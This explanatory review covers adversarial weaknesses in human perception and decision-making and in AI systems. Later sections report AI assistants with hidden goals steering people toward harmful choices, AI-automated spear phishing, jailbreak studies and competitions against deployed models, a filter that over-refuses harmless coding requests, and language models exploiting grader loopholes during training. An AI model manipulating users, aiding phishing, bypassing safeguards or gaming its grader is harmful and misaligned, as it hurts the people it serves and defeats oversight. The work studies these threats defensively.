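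The researchers also looked for recordings like "Yanny or Laurel", a 2018 clip that about half of listeners confidently hear as one name and half as the other. They filtered and slowed computer-generated speech, then chose five promising words from a list of 5,000. All five divided a group of 15 listeners. When the word was "worlds", five people heard it correctly, four heard "yikes" or something close to it, and six heard "nights" or "lights". Such recordings are rare and heavily altered, and it's doubtful that hearing the wrong word in one is a mistake a better judge would avoid.

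### Training and culture

Knowing about an illusion usually doesn't make it go away. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because one has arrowheads pointing inward at its ends and the other has them pointing outward. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but that person can give the right answer by relying on the measurement. A perceptual blind spot therefore needn't lead someone to act wrongly, provided they suspect a trick and have time to check.

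Long practice at examining images may weaken some illusions. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 radiologists, radiographers and trainee radiologists with 107 students. Participants chose the larger of two shapes whose surroundings made the smaller one look larger. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, where the shapes are circles surrounded by other circles, experts were right 49% of the time and students 29%. In the Ponzo illusion, where converging lines make one bar look longer, experts were right 61% of the time and students 52%. Experts did better on the Müller-Lyer illusion only when the lines differed greatly in length, and they did no better on Shepard's tabletops, which involves two drawings of tables.

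The experts' advantage is partial, since a score of 49% on a two-way choice is no better than chance. Wincza and colleagues suggest that experts learn to focus on one part of an image and ignore the rest. The study doesn't establish that training caused the difference. The experts were on average more than 13 years older than the students, and people who are less prone to illusions may be more likely to take up this work. Among the experts, neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day predicted who did better. None of them had practised on the illusions, so the results don't show how much direct training could help.

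Researchers have long disputed whether the visual environment people grow up in creates illusions. In the 1960s, Segall and colleagues reported that the Müller-Lyer illusion was strong among students in Illinois and weak or absent in some other societies, including the San of southern Africa. A popular explanation was that people who grow up among right-angled buildings learn to read the illusion's arrowheads as corners. If so, different early experience might prevent the illusion.

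Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Their evidence is that the illusion also occurs:

- in several species of animal
- in figures made of curves or dots
- in senses other than sight
- in people born blind who later gained sight.

They add that the statistics of natural scenes are enough to produce the illusion, even without buildings. The cross-cultural evidence is also inconsistent. In studies published in 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the illusion was strongest among the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the forests of India, and weaker among the English.

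The case against the claim that culture alone creates the Müller-Lyer illusion is strong, but it doesn't show that experience has no effect on perception. In recent tests of several other illusions, people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages differed greatly from British and American participants. If the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from inherited biases or from patterns common to all natural scenes, a change of surroundings is unlikely to remove it.

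### Why people are harder to attack

Ordinary networks are far easier to fool than people. Yuan's team had to alter human faces by a mean squared change of about 750 before people mistook half of them for monkeys, but by only 2.1 before networks did. These figures correspond to typical changes of about 27 and 1.4 levels per pixel value. The team cautions that the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they could calculate the best attack on the networks but had to guess at one for people.

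The gap is much smaller for robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues tested their images on a second robust network of the same type, so that neither it nor the people were attacked directly. People typically needed a change only about twice as large as the network did for the same effect.

Lack of access also protects people because an attacker can't practise on a frozen copy of a person, as the program that beat KataGo did with KataGo. A person who sees the same trick repeatedly may get bored, become suspicious or learn from it.

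With more time, the brain can use its many feedback connections, through which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. The networks in Elsayed's study had no such connections. This feedback may make people more robust, which would explain why the study's images rarely fooled unhurried viewers. The researchers also suggest that people may be just as vulnerable to other attacks, which researchers can't find using these networks. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest further reasons for human resistance, including richer experience, the use of vision for many purposes and a better grasp of three-dimensional structure. Networks with some of these features have proved more robust.

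Movement probably also helps, but these experiments did not test it, since participants looked at flat, still pictures. Outside the laboratory, people move their eyes and heads, walk around objects and pick them up, and a perturbation designed for one view may not work from another. Touch and hearing provide further checks, although the McGurk effect shows that an attacker who controls the input to one sense can sometimes distort what another perceives.

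Better models of the brain could weaken the protection people get from attackers' lack of access to their brains. Yuan's most successful attack on people already used a model of monkey neurons. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found image changes that altered the responses of neurons at every site they recorded in a part of the monkey brain that recognises objects. People could barely notice the changes, which had a Euclidean length of 1, less than that of turning a single pixel from black to white. But changing the responses of a few neurons doesn't necessarily change what the animal sees.

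## Experiments on human choice and judgement

An attacker who can't copy someone's brain may still be able to copy their behaviour. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a small neural network, the learner model, to predict people's choices in a simple task from their earlier choices and results.
2. They trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward whenever it steered the learner model towards the behaviour the researchers wanted.
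3. They set the trained adversary against new people.

The learner model served as a frozen copy of the human target, so the adversary could be trained against it as many times as necessary. Attackers normally have no such copy when their target is a person.

### Three tasks and their adversaries

In the choice task, people picked one of two squares 100 times and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose a particular square, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it couldn't make the target pay more often than the other square.

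In the response-inhibition task, people pressed a key when they saw a common "go" shape and held back when they saw a rare "no-go" shape. The adversary could only reorder the 350 shapes, and it received no information about how each person was doing.

The trust game had ten rounds. In each, a person received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to send back. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal.

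| Task | People used to fit the learner model | New people tested | Baseline | Result with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 484 | 157 | 50% target choices, if people had no preference | 70% target choices |
| Response inhibition | 770 | 139 | 9.5 errors, with shapes in random order | 11.7 errors |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | random repayments | significantly higher earnings for the adversary |
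| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | random repayments | significantly smaller gap in earnings |

In simulations of the choice task, the adversary at first assigned many rewards to the target square. Once the learner model was mostly choosing that square, the adversary placed rewards on the other one, where the model would probably miss them. If the model began choosing the other square, the adversary briefly assigned more rewards to the target to bring it back. Some simulated players tried the other square once, found nothing and returned to the target on the next turn, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards on the turns when they returned.

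These tactics were specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. When they swapped the adversaries, the one trained on human choices achieved only 55% against the Q-learning model, and the one trained on Q-learning achieved 58% against the human model.

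In the response-inhibition task, the adversary put more no-go shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out because a cluster would have put people on alert. The selfish adversary in the trust game repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A greedy person might do the same, and the study didn't compare the network with a human trustee, so it doesn't show that the network did this better than a person would.

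### How much the steering cost people

A program can steer people in the choice task without a neural network. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written program that won an international competition on the same task. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on, so that people could follow a slowly changing pattern. If they tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the learned adversary's result.

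Yet these participants lost very little. Someone who flips a coin before every choice has a one-half chance of collecting each reward and so averages 25, whatever the adversary does. Always choosing the same square also yields exactly 25. The participants averaged about 25 too, so they had no regret relative to either square, even though the program controlled much of what they did. They did miss some rewards, since the participants who divided their choices most evenly averaged 28. The program's control would still be enough for a seller whose only aim is to get people to choose its product.

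In a 2026 reanalysis, *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues tried to find out what the learned adversaries change. They fitted networks to people's behaviour, using only four hidden units so that the networks were simple enough to inspect. They then examined the networks' fixed points, the preferences a network settles into when the same event keeps repeating. In the choice task, the fixed point after repeated unrewarded choices of one square moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, or from a probability of about 44% to 75%. The fixed points after rewarded choices did not change significantly. This fits the tactics above, which depend on how people respond to unrewarded choices.

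It is less clear how selective the change was. Another abstract of *Attractor Inversion* says it reshaped the entire landscape of people's decisions. *Attractor Inversion* also proposes detecting manipulation by fitting such a network to each user's records and watching for unusual drift. People's initial fixed points correlated with their susceptibility at −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation in susceptibility. That is too little to reliably identify who needs protection, and drift could have innocent causes, such as a change in someone's tastes.

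### Are biases errors?

The adversary exploited a sensible habit of repeating choices that were rewarded and abandoning those that weren't. Whether this habit is a flaw depends on what counts as a bias, which psychologists have debated since the 1970s.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared people's judgements with the rules of logic and probability and treated systematic departures as errors. In one study, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that the mental shortcuts behind such errors usually work well.

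Gerd Gigerenzer emphasized that success. In his view, a shortcut is a rule fitted to an environment and should be judged by how well it works there. For example, people who have heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger one. He and Daniel Goldstein found that German students did better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so they could use the rule.

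Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain many biases as the best use of limited time and computation. One example is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. Suppose someone estimates a price by adjusting the first number mentioned. Each step of thought halves the remaining error but takes effort worth $1.50. If that number is usually $16 off, successive steps remove $8, $4, $2 and $1 of error. Only the first three are worth the effort, so the person stops $2 from the right price.

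Now a seller deliberately mentions a number that is $160 away from the right price. After three steps, the buyer is still $20 away, despite following the best policy for ordinary conversations. A buyer who distrusts the seller could take three more steps and end up $2.50 away.

Gigerenzer's account has the same consequence. An advertiser can make a poor product famous, and people who choose the brand they recognise will then buy it. In both theories, a rule does well on average over the situations people normally meet. An adversary can choose a situation where the rule does badly, just as it could show a fast-moving object to a visual system that expects slow motion. A bias that is rational in this sense may therefore still be exploitable.

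### Money pumps

Philosophers and economists have a standard example of exploitable preferences, the money pump. Suppose someone compares laptops by choosing whichever is better on more features. Three laptops have these scores:

| Laptop | Speed | Battery | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Laptop A beats laptop B on speed and battery, B beats C on speed and screen, and C beats A on battery and screen. A person who prefers whichever laptop wins on more features has intransitive preferences, because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they own C and will pay $10 for any improvement, a trader can swap it for B, then A, then C again. The person then has the laptop they started with and $30 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

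In practice, almost anyone would notice being offered C again. A person can stop the money pump without changing their preferences by refusing to pay for anything they have already given up. They would buy B and A, refuse C and lose at most $20. With *n* items, they can't lose more than *n* − 1 payments.

The defence works only if people remember earlier trades and can recognise the trader's offers. A trader could make more money by renaming the laptops, spreading the offers over several years, or taking $20 from each of a million people. The choice-task adversary was harder to notice than a money pump because people never saw the rewards they had missed.

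### Persuasion by AI systems

An adversary has far more options in conversation than when placing rewards on two squares. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with an AI assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some assistants tried to help, while others had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option.

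In decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third assistant, which had a list of psychological tactics to use, was no more effective than the manipulative assistant, which had only a hidden goal. In the money decisions, 28.9% of the third assistant's users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of the manipulative assistant's users. Most users of both still called them helpful.

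Nobody in that study risked any money. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran larger experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and offered small bonuses that participants could spend on their decisions. Participants either talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model or read cards, both of which presented arguments for one side. The cards are a more demanding comparison than a neutral assistant because they were also designed to persuade.

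The model was most effective in finance, where people who talked to it changed their investment plans more often than people who read the cards and were more likely to stake their bonus on the result. It had a smaller advantage on public policy. In health, it was more likely than the cards to reverse people's preferences when instructed to manipulate them. Without that instruction, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference they already had. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries, so results from one country don't reliably predict results in another.

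Telling the model to manipulate people changed its language more than its success at influencing them. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear, when it had these instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. People's beliefs and actions usually changed about as often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

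*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. Extra training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompts by up to 27%, mainly because the models presented more information. Being persuaded isn't necessarily a mistake, since good arguments also change people's minds, but where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. People who are usually right to be persuaded by a large number of facts are vulnerable to a source that can produce any number of them.

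### Phishing

Phishing emails are a clearer case, because nobody benefits from clicking a fraudulent link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. For two of the four groups, an AI system searched the web for information about each person, then wrote them a personal message. When this process was fully automated, 54% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 56% when a person checked the AI's messages and 54% when human experts wrote the messages.

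The control group's rate was only 12%, but its email was ordinary spam that the team had adapted to get past filters, so the experts' result is the better comparison. With about 25 people in each group, that comparison is imprecise. The true rate for the AI messages could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The participants had also signed up for a study and expected marketing emails, which may have made them less wary.

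*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written messages based on people's social media posts with phishing emails from an existing collection. Participants found the AI messages less suspicious, although the two groups had similar knowledge of phishing. Among the 35 AI messages, the more personal ones tended to arouse less suspicion (correlation −0.49). Participants only rated the messages, so the results don't show how many people would have clicked.

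### Training and experience

Training people to resist phishing has had disappointing results. In a trial that Grant Ho and colleagues reported in 2025, about 19,500 employees of an American health-care organisation received simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees who were given training when they fell for an email had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those given none.

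Experience may help more when people can learn from their mistakes. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* examined wine purchases in Britain and found that people favoured a wine more strongly when the alternatives were both worse and more expensive. Frequent buyers showed much less of this bias, perhaps because they had many chances to find out which wines they liked, though they may also have differed from other buyers in other ways. By contrast, a person who deletes a genuine email or clicks a fraudulent link often never learns of the error.

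### What limits the damage

Effects outside the laboratory are often much smaller. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, in which the average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished failures. Their own program's effect was 1.16. People outside the laboratory have distractions, competing advice and settled habits, and no single program controls everything they see.

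Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position* that suspicion also limits attacks on AI systems, because people stop relying on a system once they notice it making errors. An attacker can avoid suspicion by behaving well until the stakes are high, as the selfish adversary did in the trust game. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, well-timed attacks did more damage than frequent ones.

A second opinion helps most if it comes from someone the attacker hasn't reached, but it can also come from a machine. Heiding and colleagues found that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones. With only 18 genuine emails, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%. No one had written the phishing emails to fool that model, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better.

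Delay gives people time to check, which is why fraudsters often claim that a matter is urgent. European consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, so a seller gains less from rushing them. The law can also prohibit the manipulation itself. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only when the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A system that cost each user a few cents might escape the ban.

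Organisations can't rely on every member being careful. If each person has a 12% chance of clicking, as with the spam email above, an attacker who writes to 20 people has a 92% chance of getting at least one click. A company can protect itself by requiring a second person to approve large payments, so that one person's mistake isn't enough to send the money.

The fact that societies have long lived with fraud and propaganda is only limited evidence that human blind spots are tolerable, because some of the protection came from how much work an attack took. A skilled fraudster could study only a few victims at a time, whereas Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. Limits on payments and rights to a refund should hold up better, because they reduce the loss however clever the attacker is.

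The experiments don't show how much more harm a strong attacker would do. Their adversaries were weak in some respects. For example, the one in the choice task had a single session with each person and was trained against a model with at most ten hidden units. But the participants were unusually vulnerable, with only cents at stake, little reason to be suspicious and nobody to consult. A better test would give a persistent, adaptive adversary months with people who had real savings to lose and their usual sources of advice. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve such a test, so the closest evidence will probably come from records of actual fraud.

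## What attacks on deployed language models show

Language models are the broadest artificial learners in wide use, and people attack them constantly. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak often works on one request and fails on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, so it is much more valuable to an attacker.

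Attackers of the best-protected systems have to get past both the model's training and filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers. Some developers also monitor the model's reasoning. Tests on deployed systems measure all these layers together, and the results can go out of date quickly because a developer can change a filter at any time.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards on four leading models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group led by Adam Gleave, published it in July 2026. Gleave also worked on the attacks against KataGo. The team collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 that the software picked at random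 and 500 that one experienced attacker chose by hand.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request was impractical, so the team tried each combination on 8 requests in a domain, then on 24, and dropped any that succeeded on fewer than half at either stage. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (three quarters). Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail.

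| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Largely the same models and domains were weakest in both searches, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more efficiently.

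Newer models were not always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains. The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, already resisted every combination.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the method used to calculate them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain, cyber. The technical report also estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable, taking into account that many successful combinations are variations on the same idea. By this method, the cyber figure is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first screening. Cyber then becomes Grok 4.5's best-protected domain apart from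 biology. The ranking of the four models stays the same, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

The announcement also overstates the $58 attack's success by describing it as working in every domain tested. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What a failed search can establish

The $14,200 figure for breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical estimate based on finding no successful attacks. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker choosing at random would need about 330 tries on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200.

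But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000 working jailbreaks, and at that rate about one in seven attackers would succeed within 50 tries. The result rules out a high density of universal jailbreaks among these combinations, but it doesn't show that there are none.

The automated graders may also have missed some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67%, below the three-quarters threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the same method did identify ten biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks among the random combinations is weaker evidence than it looks.

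The most important limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which have defeated most published defences. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but say that running them at that scale would have been too expensive. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated adaptive attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), found fewer and less varied studies of defences than of attacks, partly because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

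The tests also covered only chat. Models that use tools or act over many steps give an attacker more points of entry.

### The Fable 5 episode

A month before FAR.AI's tests, two reports suggested that Claude Fable 5 was easy to break. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for approved users. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and posted examples involving cybersecurity and chemistry. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, but his post contains no evidence of its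 own.

The other report, from Amazon, had much greater consequences. Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

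Anthropic called Amazon's finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. According to Paubox, the company also tested other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

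Katie Moussouris, an outside reviewer who runs the firm Luta Security, went further. She assessed the government's report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Defenders need to find software flaws to repair them, but the same knowledge helps attackers. Whether Fable 5 had a blind spot here depends on whether a competent judge would have refused to help, and at least one competent judge, Moussouris, thought the model was right to help.

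Amazon's report therefore seems to show that Fable 5 would give some security help despite its restrictions, though it did not show that anyone had a universal jailbreak. Pliny's claim is still disputed, and both developers and people who publish jailbreaks have an interest in how the public interprets such examples.

Anthropic responded with a new filter, which also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. FAR.AI's dollar figures don't include this kind of inconvenience to ordinary users. A model that refused every request would resist all jailbreaks, but it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to account for this. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including under attack, while still answering harmless ones.

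FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the new filter was in place, so its results provide little evidence about the version released in June. On the day of the June launch, the security company 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew of, and 11 worked. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 91 had worked against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7.

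Hall's figures suggest rapid improvement, though the suspension cut the Fable 5 tests short. They also show that results depend heavily on how testers search, since 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 while FAR.AI found no universal ones. Both results could be right if most of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on too few requests to meet FAR.AI's standard.

### Public attack competitions

Competitions let thousands of people attack the same models, often with methods that no research team would think of. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. It relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and a focus on AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

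Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed on 11.4%.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, and they averaged more than 130 each. Per-attempt rates therefore combine many people who have almost no chance with a smaller number who succeed repeatedly, and a determined expert would probably do much better than 0.3% against the best model. But each break is a success on one request and may not work on another, let alone on three quarters of a domain.

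Gray Swan also uses attacks from its competitions to test newer models than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, but they show that some attacks still work on each of these models.

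### Larger models and more reasoning

Research gives little reason to expect that language models will become robust to attacks simply by growing larger. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al.) compared models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. Without adversarial training, in which a model is trained against attacks, the larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, they needed fewer examples than smaller models to become robust, but more computing.

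Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly as they used more computing power. At the model sizes tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, though the trends suggested that this might reverse for much larger models. The study used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so that prediction is uncertain.

There is better evidence that reasoning helps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers gave reasoning models more time to think. In many of their tests, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, even though the models had not been trained against those attacks. Important exceptions included requests whose harmfulness was open to interpretation. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the rule itself. The dispute over Fable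 5 and software vulnerabilities was partly about what such a rule should forbid.

Evidence from commercial models also suggests that reasoning helps defend against attacks. In Cisco's tests of 15 models, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a 45-point drop in the success rate of attacks spread over several messages. Timm and colleagues report that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to detect the attack and a monitor can read the reasoning before the answer appears. Gleave had long doubted that developers could build effective defences. The introduction to an interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, lists the rise of reasoning among the developments that changed the outlook.

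In Cisco's tests, attacks were often more successful when spread over several messages. Single-message attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 2.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for multi-message attacks. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, and for two other models it rose by more than 54 percentage points. Three Amazon models, however, were less vulnerable to multi-message attacks than to single-message ones. Because the effect varies by model, a test that uses only one kind of attack can rank models misleadingly.

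### Cost as a measure of security

Some of the clearest evidence that attacks are taking more effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

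At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the seven hours would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower estimate for the two strongest models it tested. The institute and FAR.AI tested different models, so this doesn't contradict the leaderboard, but it shows why random search may cost far more than a skilled attacker would spend.

The cost of an attack also means little without an estimate of what the attacker gains. Someone who spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and uses it for 1,000 requests pays $14 per answer, and can share the method with others until the developer blocks it. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate enough to help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework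 grades AI jailbreaks*). On that scale, Amazon's finding might score high on ease of use but low on capability.

Attackers can also choose a weaker model instead of breaking a strong one. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported success rates of 98% to 100% against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro across the high-risk domains it tested. One public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst in the tracker of AI safety risks described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to use the developer's filters, so improvements to hosted systems provide no protection there.

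A company's poor security ranking can be temporary. In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, much as FAR.AI had. The newer Grok 4.7 High now ranks third on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Much of the difference between companies therefore seems to come from how much work they put into safeguards.

None of these figures establishes a limit on how secure a language model can become. The difficulty of attacks could keep rising, level off, or fall once someone automates what experts now do by hand. The theorems about language models don't settle this either, because nobody has shown that deployed systems meet the theorems' assumptions. Two models six months apart are too few to support a forecast, and each new test involves different defences as well as different attackers.

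The public record of jailbreaks is also incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing what they find, and companies with an incentive to play down reported jailbreaks. Some researchers may not report a jailbreak because looking for one can violate the developer's rules. Criminals have even less reason to report one, since the developer would probably then block it.

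## Whether alignment must assume that attackers will always find a way in

An AI system can face an adversary even if nobody wants to attack it, because training itself searches for weaknesses. Developers often train a model by having it produce many answers, scoring them with a second learned system, the grader, and reinforcing the highest-scoring ones. Training reinforces an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the grader just as strongly as one that deserves its score.

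Suppose that one answer in 100,000 fools the grader into scoring it above every honest answer. A developer who inspects a few hundred answers will probably not see one. But a million answers contain ten on average, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 22,000, so the highest-scoring answer is almost certain to be one that fools the grader. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, even though it doesn't rank a million answers at once, because whatever scores well becomes more common in the next round.

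### Which weaknesses training finds

A flaw in a grader affects training only if the model being trained produces answers that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this with language models that judged answers to maths problems. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each trick, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time earns about three rewards in a batch of 256, while one that appears in 0.5% and works 90% of the time earns about one.

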